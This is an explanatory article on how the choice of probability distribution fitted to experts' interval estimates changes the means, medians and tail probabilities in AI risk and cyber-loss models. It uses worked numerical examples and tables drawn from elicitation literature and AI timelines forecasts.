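# How the choice of probability distribution changes AI risk estimates built from expert intervals

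## What does a 90% interval say, and what does it leave out?

Quantitative models of AI risk estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability and how much harm their use will cause. Past data are rarely enough to answer either question, so modellers ask each expert for a range and how sure they are that the true value lies inside it. This is called expert elicitation, which O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes as turning what experts know into a probability distribution for an uncertain quantity. However, a range doesn't fully specify a distribution, and usually someone other than the expert chooses the rest.

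An expert on computer crime might be 90% sure that the loss from a certain kind of attack lies between 1 and 100 million dollars. (All losses below are in millions of dollars.) A probability distribution for that loss would assign a probability to every range of values, such as between 1 and 2, above 40, or below 0.3. It can be written as the cumulative distribution, F(x), the probability that the loss is x or less. The curve of F rises from 0 on the left to 1 on the right and never falls.

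Reading the same curve from probability to loss gives quantiles. The 95th percentile, or the quantile at 0.95, is the loss that has 95% of the probability below it, and the median is the 50th percentile. The mean, or expected value, is the average of all possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. The mean and median can differ greatly. If a loss is 10 with a probability of 99% and 10,000 with a probability of 1%, the median is 10 and the mean is about 110.

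The tails are the parts of the distribution beyond the expert's range, here the losses under 1 and over 100. Statisticians call a tail heavy when its probability falls more slowly than an exponential curve, so that extreme values still have a non-negligible probability.

Modellers usually choose a family of distributions, meaning a set of curves that share one formula, and then pick the member whose quantiles match the expert's. This is called fitting. The normal family contains the symmetric bell curves, each with its own centre and spread. A lognormal distribution describes a positive quantity whose logarithm is normal, and it stretches far to the right. A uniform distribution is flat between two endpoints. Fitting a two-parameter family to two quantiles takes only simple algebra. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) sets out the equations for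 a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s. For the loss example, they become m − 1.645s = 1 and m + 1.645s = 100, so m is 50.5 and s is about 30.

### Two points on a curve

On the usual reading, the expert's answer gives two points on the distribution, F(1) = 0.05 and F(100) = 0.95. This reading assumes that the interval is central, with 5% on each side, but the expert might put 2% below it and 8% above. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, note that modellers often have to make this assumption before they can do any further probability modelling. It isn't needed for checking only coverage, the share of an expert's intervals that contain the true value.

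With the 10% split evenly, and with no loss below zero, the answer leaves this much room:

| Quantity | Values compatible with the interval |
|---|---|
| Chance of a loss below 1 | 5% |
| Chance of a loss above 100 | 5% |
| Median loss | anything from 1 to 100 |
| Chance of a loss above 1,000 | anything from 0 to 5% |
| Mean loss | anything above about 5.9, with no upper limit |

The chance of a loss above 1,000 can be anywhere from 0% to 5%. It cannot exceed 5% because every loss above 1,000 is also a loss above 100, and the chance of a loss above 100 is 5%. It equals 5% if every loss above 100 is also above 1,000, and it is zero if no loss exceeds 150. Both distributions match both endpoints of the expert's interval.

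The mean is smallest, at about $5.9 million, when 5% of the probability is at zero, 90% is just above $1 million and 5% is just above $100 million. The interval sets no upper limit on the mean. If the top 5% is at $1 billion, it adds $50 million to the mean, and if it is at $100 billion, it adds $5 billion. A known cap on losses would limit the mean, but a high cap helps little. With losses capped at $1 trillion, the mean could still reach about $50 billion.

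The interval leaves the distribution inside the range almost as open as outside it. TU Delft's *How to construct experts' distributions*, a university course page, uses an expert whose 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 10, 40 and 65. That expert gives a 45% chance that the value is between 10 and 40, but hasn't said whether 15 is likelier than 35.

Asking an expert more about the middle of the distribution does little to narrow the tail. If the expert on computer crime also gives a median, the chance of a loss above 1,000 can still be anywhere between 0 and 5%. Asking about the tail itself helps more. If the expert adds that a loss above 1,000 has a 1% chance, that probability is fixed, but the mean still has no upper limit because the losses in that 1% of cases can be arbitrarily large.

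Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, makes the same point with an expert whose median and quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles) exactly match a standard normal curve but also match infinitely many other distributions. Gosling adds that experts can often judge probabilities only to a precision of about 0.05, and that once the analyst allows for this, practically any symmetric curve with a single peak will fit. In the loss example, 0.05 is the total probability of a loss above the interval's upper limit.

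### Percentiles, hard limits and plausible values

All of this assumes that 1 and 100 are percentiles, but people also write pairs of numbers the same way to mean other things.

The two numbers may be meant as hard limits, so that the loss cannot be under 1 or over 100. The chance of a loss above 1,000 is then exactly zero, and the mean has to lie between 1 and 100. In Guesstimate, an online tool that runs calculations on uncertain numbers, the reading depends on the shape the user chooses. According to its manual page *Input Types*, the tool treats "1 to 100" as the ends of a 90% interval under a normal or lognormal shape, but as the full range of possible values under a uniform shape. A user who switches from lognormal to uniform to see whether the shape matters therefore also removes, perhaps without noticing, the 10% of probability that lay outside the range. The simulation package GoldSim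 allows both readings too. According to GoldSim's *Triangular Distribution*, when a user enters a low, a most likely and a high value, the software treats the low and high values as the minimum and maximum by default. The user has to tick a box to make them the 10th and 90th percentiles.

The numbers may instead be the lowest and highest plausible values, with a confidence level that the expert adds afterwards. The IDEA protocol, a widely used procedure in which experts answer, discuss and answer again, works this way. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people such questions about events on the Great Barrier Reef, including the density of a coral-eating starfish. The protocol uses this format because earlier research found that people are less overconfident when they set their own level of confidence. But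 Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that the format does not define the best estimate as a mean, a median or a mode (the single most likely value), and that experts are not asked how the remaining probability falls outside the bounds. They write that the method "was not designed, on its own, to elicit a probability distribution". If the expert on computer crime had given 1 and 100 as plausible bounds and then claimed 80% confidence in them, the chance of a loss above 1,000 could be anything up to 20%.

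Each expert picks a different confidence level, so analysts have to convert the intervals to a common level before comparing them. Hemming and colleagues did this by scaling the distance from the best estimate to each bound in proportion to the confidence level. With a best estimate of 10 and a 90% interval from 1 to 100, the 80% interval runs from 2 to 90. If the expert is only 60% sure of the same range, the rule gives a 90% interval from −3.5 to 145, even though a loss cannot be negative. The team cut such intervals off at the limit of possible values. They used the rule to prepare graphs for discussion, and in their experience fitting a lognormal or another family instead made little difference to the graphs or the discussion. Linear scaling is probably fine for that purpose, but using it still means assuming something about the distribution's shape before anyone has chosen a family.

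Experts may not distinguish between these readings. O'Hagan asked people on a training course how long a taxi ride to Heathrow might take. He first asked some for a time they were 95% confident the ride would not exceed, and others for a "plausible" upper bound they were almost sure it would not exceed. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. O'Hagan points out that this was one small sample, but it suggests that a modeller may assign a bound a more exact probability than the expert had in mind. SHELF, the elicitation protocol that O'Hagan helped to develop, accordingly opens with a plausible range whose exact confidence does not matter. This range is meant to get experts thinking about the full spread of possibilities, and the quantiles used for fitting come from later questions.

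### From a question to a headline number

To build an AI risk model, the modeller breaks a large problem into parts and asks experts for an interval for each part. Someone then chooses a family of probability distributions for each interval and fits it. A Monte Carlo simulation draws one random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. The modeller takes the headline number from that distribution.

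Fitting a distribution to the expert's interval requires choosing a shape, and every later draw depends on that choice. To draw a loss, the computer can pick a random number u between 0 and 1 and look up the quantile at u. The expert supplied that quantile only for u = 0.05 and u = 0.95. For any other u, such as 0.4 or 0.97, it comes from the formula for the chosen distribution. In 10,000 runs, about 500 losses will exceed 100, the expert's 95th percentile, and the expert gave no indication of how large those losses should be.

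In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built a chain of this kind for harm. For each of nine types of attack, they modelled the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. For one type, ransomware aimed at small firms, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these factors would change as AI systems solved harder test problems. The experts answered in the IDEA format, giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a confidence level. The modellers then treated the bounds as quantiles and the best guess as a mode. They fitted beta distributions, which range from 0 to 1, to the probabilities, and PERT distributions to quantities such as the number of attackers. A PERT distribution is a beta distribution stretched between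 a minimum and a maximum, with a given most likely value. The minimum and maximum were set by the fitting routine, so a plausible range given by an expert could be treated as a pair of percentiles and end up inside hard limits that no expert had stated. The simulation drew all its inputs from one expert at a time, which kept a pessimist's estimates together, and its main output was expected economic damage per year.

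Forecasts of arrival dates are built in much the same way. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In one of their two methods, they listed the gaps between an AI that has mastered a benchmark of research engineering and a superhuman coder, and gave an 80% interval, in months, for each. They turned nearly all of these intervals into lognormals, which put the median at the geometric mean of the two ends. Lifland's interval for the gap in cost and speed ran from 1 to 48 months, so its median was the square root of 48, about 6.9 months, where a normal curve would have put it at 24.5. The simulation added up the gaps, allowed for AI speeding up its own development, and gave Lifland a median of 2028, with an 80% interval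 from 2025 to beyond 2050. Its successor, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts full automation of coding about three to five years later.

Lifland and Jurkovic supplied some of the expert estimates themselves, so they knew what shape their intervals would take. In other cases, a facilitator or modeller may choose the distribution, or the software may set it. In *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes*, the facilitator shows the fitted curve to the expert, who can adjust the answers until the curve looks right. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describe a less careful norm, in which the choice often depends on mathematical convenience and on which families the software offers. In Squiggle, a small programming language for estimates, typing "to" between two numbers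 creates a lognormal with those numbers as the ends of its 90% interval.

The quality of the fit doesn't reveal a bad choice of distribution either. The normal and the lognormal each have two parameters, so both can fit an interval from 1 to 100 exactly. If the expert gives a third quantile, a two-parameter distribution will usually miss slightly, which is at least some evidence of how well it suits the expert's beliefs.

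How much the choice of distribution family matters depends on which figure an assessment reports. Forecasts of arrival dates usually give a median year with an interval around it. A median depends only on how many simulated futures fall on each side, so if it is 2030, moving one future's arrival from 2045 to 2090 doesn't change it. The family can still change the median year by shifting the middle of each input, as it does with the 6.9 and 24.5 months. Expected harm is a mean, so every simulated loss counts in proportion to its size. When Murray and colleagues ran the ransomware model on their human experts' answers, a minority of very bad years raised the average loss above the 75th percentile of the simulated losses. Some assessments ask for the chance of extreme harm, such as a loss above 1,000 in the example. That chance depends on the tail, and the family alone determines where it falls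 between 0 and 5%.

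## How far apart are normal, lognormal and uniform fits to the same interval?

For the expert's 90% interval of $1 million to $100 million, a normal fit gives an average loss of $50.5 million and a lognormal fit gives $26.6 million. A loss above $1 billion is practically impossible under the normal fit but has about a 1 in 2,000 chance under the lognormal.

### Fitting each family

If the interval runs from L to U, its ends lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean of a normal curve, so the mean is (L + U)/2 and the standard deviation is (U − L)/3.29. *Determining distribution parameters from quantiles* (Cook, 2010) shows that the same algebra works for any family whose members are stretched and shifted copies of one curve.

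For the lognormal, Cook takes the logarithm of each end and fits a normal curve to the results. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln(U/L)/3.29. The median is √(LU), the geometric mean of the two ends, and the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2). The mean is higher than the median because equal steps in the logarithm are larger in dollars above the median than below it. For the interval from 1 to 100, the median is 10 and σ is 1.40. On the log scale, one standard deviation above the median is a loss of about 40.5, which is 30.5 more than the median, while one standard deviation below is about 2.5, which is only 7.5 less.

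A uniform distribution can fit the interval in two ways. If L and U are hard limits, the distribution is flat between them. If they are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the interval covers 90% of the distribution's width, so the distribution extends (U − L)/18 beyond each end. A log-uniform distribution is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a loss between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100.

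The log-logistic distribution looks much like the lognormal in the middle but has a heavier tail. The chance of a loss above x is 1/(1 + (x/√(LU))^β), where a smaller β means a heavier tail. At U, the 95th percentile, the odds are 19 to 1 that the loss is lower, so β is 2 ln 19/ln(U/L), or 5.89/ln(U/L).

| Family | Fit to a 90% interval | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | standard deviation (U − L)/3.29 | (L + U)/2 | (L + U)/2 |
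| Lognormal | σ = ln(U/L)/3.29 | √(LU) | √(LU) × exp(σ²/2) |
| Log-logistic | β = 5.89/ln(U/L) | √(LU) | √(LU) × (π/β)/sin(π/β) if β is above 1, otherwise infinite |
| Uniform, hard limits | flat from L to U | (L + U)/2 | (L + U)/2 |
| Uniform, widened | each end moved out by (U − L)/18 | (L + U)/2 | (L + U)/2 |
| Log-uniform, hard limits | logarithm flat from ln L to ln U | √(LU) | (U − L)/ln(U/L) |
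| Log-uniform, widened | U multiplied and L divided by (U/L)^(1/18) | √(LU) | same formula, with the new ends |

If the expert is 80% sure of the range, L and U are the 10th and 90th percentiles. On a normal curve those are 2.563 standard deviations apart, so 2.563 replaces 3.29 for both the normal and the lognormal. The odds that the value is below U fall to 9 to 1, so β becomes 4.39/ln(U/L). The widened uniform extends (U − L)/8 beyond each end of the range.

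### The interval from 1 to 100

Here are the results for the loss example, in millions of dollars:

| Family | Median | Mean | Chance below 0 | Chance above 50 | Chance above 200 | Chance above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50.5 | 50.5 | 4.7% | 51% | 3 in 10 million | practically zero |
| Lognormal | 10 | 26.6 | 0 | 13% | 1.6% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Log-logistic | 10 | 38.8 | 0 | 11% | 2.1% | 1 in 362 |
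| Uniform, 1 to 100 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 0 | 51% | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform, −4.5 to 105.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 4.1% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 100 | 10 | 21.5 | 0 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Log-uniform, 0.77 to 129 | 10 | 25.1 | 0 | 19% | 0 | 0 |

The median in this table is 50.5 for every family that is symmetric in dollars and 10 for every family that is symmetric in the logarithm of dollars, so it depends on the scale but not on the family within that scale. The chance of a loss above 1,000 does depend on the family. The lognormal and the widened log-uniform use the same scale, have the same median, match both of the expert's percentiles and have means within 6% of each other, but the log-uniform cannot produce any loss above 129.

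The normal fit has the higher mean and the lognormal fit has the heavier upper tail, so which one implies more risk depends on the statistic. Expected damage is nearly twice as high with the normal, but the chance of a billion-dollar loss is negligible unless the distribution is lognormal or has an even heavier tail.

For an interval of 1 to 100, the normal fit gives a higher chance than the lognormal of exceeding any threshold between 1 and 100, and a lower chance of exceeding any threshold above 100. The same reversal occurs at the upper limit of any interval with a positive lower end. To find the chance of exceeding x, the normal fit uses the position of x relative to the lower and upper limits, L and U, while the lognormal fit uses the position of ln x relative to ln L and ln U. The logarithm curve bends downwards, so it is above the straight line joining its values at L and U when x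 is between them, and below that line when x is beyond U. A loss of 50 is therefore fairly high in the lognormal fit and average in the normal fit. A loss of 1,000 is 3.3 standard deviations above the mean on the lognormal's log scale, and more than 31 in the normal fit.

The fits also differ in how much of the mean comes from losses above 100. These losses make up 5% of cases under all three unbounded fits, but they contribute about 11% of the normal's mean, 40% of the lognormal's and 61% of the log-logistic's. The average loss in those cases is 113 under the normal, 215 under the lognormal and 474 under the log-logistic. About two-fifths of the lognormal mean therefore comes from a range for which the expert gave only the total probability.

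The normal fit also gives a 4.7% chance of a negative loss, which makes no sense here. That is nearly all of the 5% probability that the expert put below $1 million. If a modeller discards the negative draws, the mean rises to $53.6 million and the chance of a loss below $1 million falls from 5% to about 0.35%, so the curve no longer matches the expert's answer.

### Wider intervals and lower confidence

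The ratio U/L largely decides how much of this matters. With the lower end fixed at 1, the results are:

| 90% interval | Normal mean | Lognormal median | Lognormal mean | Log-logistic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 3.16 | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| 1 to 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 26.6 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 500.5 | 31.6 | 287 | infinite |
| 1 to 10,000 | 5,000.5 | 100 | 5,036 | infinite |

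When an expert knows the answer to within a factor of two, the choice of distribution hardly matters except in the far tail. The means differ by less than 4% and the medians by about 6%, which is probably less than the expert's own imprecision. But the chance of a loss above 4, twice the upper limit, is 4 in 10 million under the lognormal and 1 in 6,860 under the log-logistic, so an assessment of very rare events would still have to consider the choice.

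As the interval widens, the medians keep moving apart, and for the interval from 1 to 10,000 they differ by a factor of 50. The normal's mean is 1.4 times the lognormal's when U is 10 times L, and 1.9 times when U is 100 times L. But σ grows with the width of the interval, and the factor exp(σ²/2) grows faster still, so the lognormal's mean overtakes the normal's when U is about 9,800 times L.

At 80% confidence, the normal and lognormal means are equal when U is about 103 times L, a much lower ratio than at 90%. Suppose the expert on computer crime gives the same two numbers, 1 and 100, but is only 80% sure of them. The normal mean stays at 50.5, because it depends only on the midpoint. The lognormal mean rises from 26.6 to 50.2, and the chance of a loss above 1,000 rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 193. The log-logistic mean becomes infinite. A modeller who uses a log scale should therefore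 check the confidence level especially carefully, since mistaking an 80% interval for a 90% one nearly halves the lognormal mean in this example.

### How fast the tails fall

One way to compare tails is to double the threshold repeatedly and see how much the probability drops. All three unbounded fits start from a 5% chance of a loss above 100.

Under the normal, doubling the threshold to 200 divides that chance by about 150,000. The normal tail falls roughly as exp(−x²/2s²), where s is the standard deviation and x is the distance from the mean, so each further step of the same size divides the chance by more than the last. Under the lognormal, the same doubling divides the chance by only 3.1. The next two doublings, to 400 and 800, divide it by 3.8 and 4.8, so the lognormal tail, though heavy, also keeps getting steeper. Under the log-logistic, each doubling divides the chance by about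 2.4, however far out the threshold is. This is a power-law tail, and its exponent, called the tail index, is the log-logistic's β, which is 1.28 here.

Knowing that a quantity is positive, or that its distribution is symmetric, doesn't settle how quickly extreme values become unlikely. The Weibull family, which engineers often use for times to failure, takes only positive values, like the lognormal. Fitted to the interval from 1 to 100 with Cook's formula for two quantiles, it is clearly skewed, with a median of 19 and a mean of 31. But its tail falls only slightly more slowly than an exponential, and the chance of a loss above 1,000 is about 1 in 9 billion. The Cauchy family is symmetric and bell-shaped like the normal. Fitted by Cook's method, it is centred on 50.5 and gives a loss above 1,000 a chance of 1 in 380.

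The tail index also determines whether a power-law distribution has a finite mean. The mean of a positive quantity is the area under the curve that gives the chance of exceeding each x. Each doubling of x covers a stretch twice as wide as the one before, so the successive areas shrink and add up to a finite total only if the probability falls by more than half at each doubling. This requires an index above 1. A log-logistic fit has an index of 1 or lower, and therefore an infinite mean, when U is at least 361 times L at 90% confidence (361 is 19 squared), or 81 times L at 80%. Experts who think in orders of magnitude can easily give ranges that wide.

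Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, say that models with an infinite mean often fit data on large losses better than the alternatives, though they acknowledge the objection that the world contains a finite amount of money. A modeller can make the mean finite by imposing a bound or a lighter tail, but they warn that the results may then vary with the correction or mislead. The log-logistic fit to an interval from $1 million to $1 billion shows the problem. If any loss above $1 trillion is counted as $1 trillion, the mean is about $760 million. With a cap of $100 trillion, it is about $1.7 billion. The mean depends largely on the cap, which the expert never mentioned. For the lognormal fit to the same interval, a $1 trillion cap changes the mean of $287 million by less than $1 million.

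A Monte Carlo simulation with an infinite-mean input still runs and returns a finite average, because the average of any finite set of draws is finite. But that average doesn't settle on a value as the number of draws increases. Medians and other quantiles do, and Chen and Wang recommend methods based on ranked values when an infinite mean is possible.

### Reasons for choosing a family

The interval can't identify the family, so only knowledge about the quantity itself can justify the choice. The usual argument for the normal and the lognormal is based on how causes combine. *Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences* (Limpert, Stahel and Abbt, 2001) attributes both kinds of variation to many independent forces, whose effects add in the normal case and multiply in the lognormal case.

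The additive argument rests on the central limit theorem, which states that the sum of many independent quantities is close to normal if none of them dominates. Steinhardt's forecasting notes, *Common Probability Distributions*, give the example of the temperature in a city at a given time of year, which depends on wind, cloud cover, ocean currents and pollution. Human height is also close to normal within each sex, but not across both, because sex is a single large cause of variation. A normal distribution can fit the middle of the data well and still fail at the extremes. According to the notes, no woman should be taller than 6 feet 8 inches under a normal curve, yet many women have reached that height. Someone who models a computer-crime loss as normal has to assume that the loss is the sum of many separate costs of similar size, and then rely on the approximation at the extremes, where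 it is least reliable.

For many losses the multiplicative argument seems more natural. The damage from an attack might be the number of machines infected, times the days each is out of use, times the cost per day. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, so if there are many independent factors and none dominates, the central limit theorem makes the product roughly lognormal. This example has only three factors, and if a modeller estimates each one separately, the argument supports a lognormal for their product rather than for each factor.

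Mitzenmacher explains in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* that small changes to a multiplicative process can also produce a power law. In one example, a person's income doubles with a probability of one third and halves with a probability of two thirds at each step. The distribution of income tends towards a lognormal, but if nobody can fall below a minimum income, it settles into a power law with an index of exactly 1, which has an infinite mean. If the process runs for a random length of time, as when a survey covers people of different ages, the upper tail also follows a power law, although the middle of the distribution can look lognormal. A modeller who justifies a lognormal by arguing that causes multiply is therefore also assuming that the process has no minimum and that its length doesn't vary in this way.

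Data could in principle distinguish a lognormal from a power law, but Mitzenmacher notes that a lognormal with a large σ can look like a power law over several orders of magnitude. The evidence on extreme losses also comes mostly from the few largest observations. Chen and Wang suggest estimating the tail index from roughly the top 1% to 5% of a sample, which is 10 to 50 losses out of 1,000. Two studies of cyber losses that they cite, Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020), found tail indices between 0.6 and 0.7, subject to that limitation. If a modeller kept the lognormal fit up to 100 and attached a power-law tail with an index in that range, the curve would still match both of the expert's percentiles. But the chance of a loss above 1,000 would be between 1.0% and 1.3%, at least 20 times the lognormal's figure, and the mean would be infinite. These indices describe past losses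 across many incidents, and an expert may have good reason to think that one particular kind of attack is more limited. Even so, they make the lognormal hard to defend as the cautious choice for cyber losses.

The log-logistic usually has a more practical justification. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) uses a shifted version to combine the judgements of several experts who each give three quantiles. That version can be symmetric or skewed in either direction, and its quantiles have a simple formula, which makes it easy to sample from. The paper notes that its method would also work with other distributions. These are good reasons for using the family in software, but they don't show whether extreme values follow a power law, which the ordinary log-logistic always assumes.

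Bounded distributions should be used only when the quantity has known limits. Hubbard and Seiersen, in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, treat the ends of a triangular distribution as a 100% interval and recommend that shape when the range has absolute limits. The number of records stolen from a database, for example, cannot exceed the number it holds. The same condition applies to PERT distributions. For the uniform distribution, Guesstimate's manual adds a second condition, that every value in the range is equally likely. The ends of an expert's 90% interval are not absolute limits, because the expert leaves a 10% chance that the value falls outside them.

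Some modellers choose a uniform distribution to avoid favouring any value, but they still have to choose a scale, because a distribution that is flat in dollars is not flat in orders of magnitude. If every loss from $1 to $100 is equally likely, the chance of a loss below $10 is 9%. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, the chance is 50%.

These arguments explain how outcomes vary from case to case when many causes add or multiply. But an expert is often unsure about a single number, such as the months until an AI system reaches some level of ability. There are no past cases of such a number, so the arguments have to apply to the expert's reasoning instead. A lognormal may be reasonable if the expert reached the range by multiplying several uncertain factors, and something closer to a normal may be better if the expert added up the lengths of many separate stages.

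A stated central value can help check this. Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a guide for builders of health simulations, suggests that a lognormal may suit a positive, unbounded quantity whose reported value is close to the geometric mean of the interval's ends. In the loss example, an expert whose median is about 10 is probably thinking in multiples, and one whose median is about 50 is probably thinking in dollars. A median of 25 would fit neither curve, so the modeller would need a distribution family with more parameters. Even a median of exactly 10 would not distinguish a lognormal from a log-logistic.

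## When does a model magnify the difference, and when does it cancel it?

Models usually add an expert's estimate to other estimates, multiply it by them, take its logarithm or compare it with a threshold, and each of these operations changes how much the choice of distribution family matters. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which uses Monte Carlo simulation to assess pollution risks, gives a rule of thumb in its *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) that the range of a model's output generally depends more on the ranges of the inputs than on their shapes. The input shapes can still strongly affect the shape of the output. The rule works well for some calculations and badly for others.

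### Sums

Suppose a model adds up the losses from ten independent attacks, each with the expert's 90% interval of $1 million to $100 million. If all ten losses are normal, the total has a mean of $505 million and a standard deviation of about $95 million, so the chance of a total above $1 billion is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten are lognormal, that chance is about 1%.

Large totals arise differently under the two distributions. With normal losses, the most likely way to reach 1,000 is for all ten to be close to 100. With lognormal losses, nine are usually ordinary and add up to about 240, while the tenth is above 760. Each of the ten losses has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that large. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) calls the lognormal pattern the principle of a single big jump. If the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one of them is much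 larger than the other, whereas light-tailed quantities contribute about equally.

*From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) gives the corresponding formula. Far enough into the tail, the chance that a sum of n such quantities exceeds x is n times the chance that a single one does. The formula holds for the lognormal, but only as a limit. In the loss example it gives 0.5%, about half the true probability, because a threshold of 1,000 is still low enough for the other nine losses to affect whether the total exceeds it.

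One heavy-tailed input is enough to change the extremes. Changing one of the ten losses from normal to lognormal lowers the mean total by 5%, from 505 to 481, but raises the chance of a total above 1,000 from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 500. This matters for models like the one in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025), which can add up losses from successive stages of a workflow in which AI runs some of the stages. Data on AI failures are scarce, so Perrier suggests borrowing a distribution from comparable machinery and replacing a small share of the draws with draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. The most extreme totals would then come almost entirely from that small share, and Perrier proposes using expert judgement to set both the size of the share and the tail of the distribution.

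Adding losses together brings the medians of the two families closer. For a single loss, the median is 50.5 with a normal distribution and 10 with a lognormal, a factor of five. For the total of ten losses, the medians are 505 and a little over 200. With more losses the ratio would approach 1.9, the ratio of the two means, because a sum of many independent terms has a small relative spread, so its median lies close to its mean. The median of a long sum therefore depends partly on the tails of the input distributions, which help determine the means. Adding the ten lognormal medians would give 100, about half the median of the total.

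### Products and correlated inputs

The logarithms of the factors add up, so the σ of a product of independent lognormals is the square root of the sum of their squared σ's. In the earlier example of machines infected times days out of use times cost per day, if each factor has a 90% interval from 1 to 10 in its own units, each σ is 0.70 and the product's σ is 1.21. This gives the product a 90% interval from about 4.3 to 232. Multiplying the three lower ends and the three upper ends would give 1 to 1,000, which is much too wide.

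Multiplying independent factors compounds differences in their means, because the mean of the product is the product of the means. For an interval from 1 to 10, the normal mean is 5.5 and the lognormal mean is 4.04, a ratio of 1.36. The product of three such factors has a mean of 166 with normals and 66 with lognormals, a ratio of 2.5, and with ten factors the ratio is about 22. If each interval's upper bound were only twice its lower bound, the ratio for ten factors would be 1.4.

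These calculations assume that the factors are independent. If they tend to be high together, both sums and products spread out more. If the logarithms of two lognormal factors have correlation ρ, the squared σ of their product is σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂. If the three factors in the example are perfectly correlated, their σ's add up to 2.1. The 90% interval is then 1 to 1,000 after all, and the mean rises from 66 to 287 while the median stays at 31.6. Three perfectly correlated normal factors have a mean product of 290, so in this case correlation happens to cancel nearly all of the disagreement about the mean. The tails still differ, because the chance of a product above 10,000 is 0.3% with the lognormals and a few in a billion with the normals.

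EPA's *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), a guide to assessing risk at polluted sites, gives a less extreme example. It estimates how much of a chemical anglers take in from fish by multiplying meal size by the number of meals a year, both lognormal. People who eat fish more often may also eat larger portions, and a survey of 250 anglers on the Savannah River found such a correlation. When the rank correlation between the two inputs rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the median intake stays at 1.1 micrograms a day, but the mean rises from 1.6 to 2.0, the 95th percentile from 4.4 to 6.5, and the 97.5th from 5.7 to 9.0. The share of anglers above the advisory limit of 7.0 therefore rises from less than 2.5% to more than 2.5%.

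For sums of lognormals, correlation matters less at the very end of the tail. *Tail Asymptotics of Random Sum and Maximum of Log-Normal Risks* (2014) proves that the single big jump still dominates there under fairly general forms of dependence. This result holds in the limit, but most assessments concern thresholds well short of it.

### Logarithms and thresholds

Some AI forecasts use an input only through its logarithm. They are based on how many times an AI system's time horizon must double to reach a target. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by today's horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic each set their own target in one of their models, and Lifland's has an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. Under a lognormal, its median is 10 years and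 it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding about a million years. A million-year target is 100,000 times the median but needs only about 17 more doublings, which would take six or seven years at a steady 4.7 months each.

Taking logarithms also brings the results from different heavy-tailed families closer together. In the loss example, the loss with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded is 756 under the lognormal and 2,216 under the log-logistic, but the base-10 logarithms of these losses are 2.9 and 3.3. The log-logistic fit to an interval from 1 to 1,000 has an infinite mean, but the mean of its logarithm is finite and equal to the lognormal's.

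A logarithm compresses large values but stretches differences near zero. The step from 0.01 down to 0.0001 becomes as large as the step from 100 up to 10,000, so a lower tail that hardly affected the average loss can start to matter. A logarithm is undefined for negative values, so it cannot be applied to a normal fit that allows them. An exponential undoes the compression, so if the number of doublings is normal, the resulting horizon is lognormal.

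When a model's result depends only on whether a loss exceeds a threshold, such as $50 million, losses of $60 million and $60 billion count the same, and only the probability of exceeding the threshold matters. If the threshold is at the upper end of the expert's interval, every fitted family gives the same 5% probability. At other thresholds the families give different probabilities, even inside the interval. For a $50 million threshold, the normal gives a probability about four times as high as the lognormal does.

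Hamed and Bedient (1997), in *On the Effect of Probability Distributions of Input Variables*, tried normal, lognormal and uniform inputs in a model of cancer risk from swallowing soil contaminated with benzene, and calculated the chance that the risk exceeded a threshold. The choice of distribution had a moderate effect on that chance when the threshold was the 50th percentile of the risk in an earlier study, and a much greater effect when it was the 95th. Unlike the 5% chance of a loss above 100, the threshold was a percentile of the model's output, so matching the inputs' percentiles would not have made the distributions agree on the chance of exceeding it. The choice of distribution did not change which inputs mattered most.

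### Doubling times and doubling rates

Lifland and Jurkovic use a lognormal for the time the horizon takes to double, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. A normal with the same interval would be centred on the midpoint, 5.75 months. If the expert were instead asked how many doublings to expect in a year, the same belief would give an interval of 1.33 to 4.8. A normal with that interval would be centred on 3.07 doublings a year, or one every 3.9 months. The centre moves from 5.75 to 3.9 months only because the question was asked differently.

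The lognormal has a median of 4.7 months whether the modeller applies it to the time or to the rate. Converting a time to a rate only changes the sign of its logarithm, and a normally distributed variable is still normal when its sign changes. In general, the three medians are the arithmetic, harmonic and geometric means of the interval's ends.

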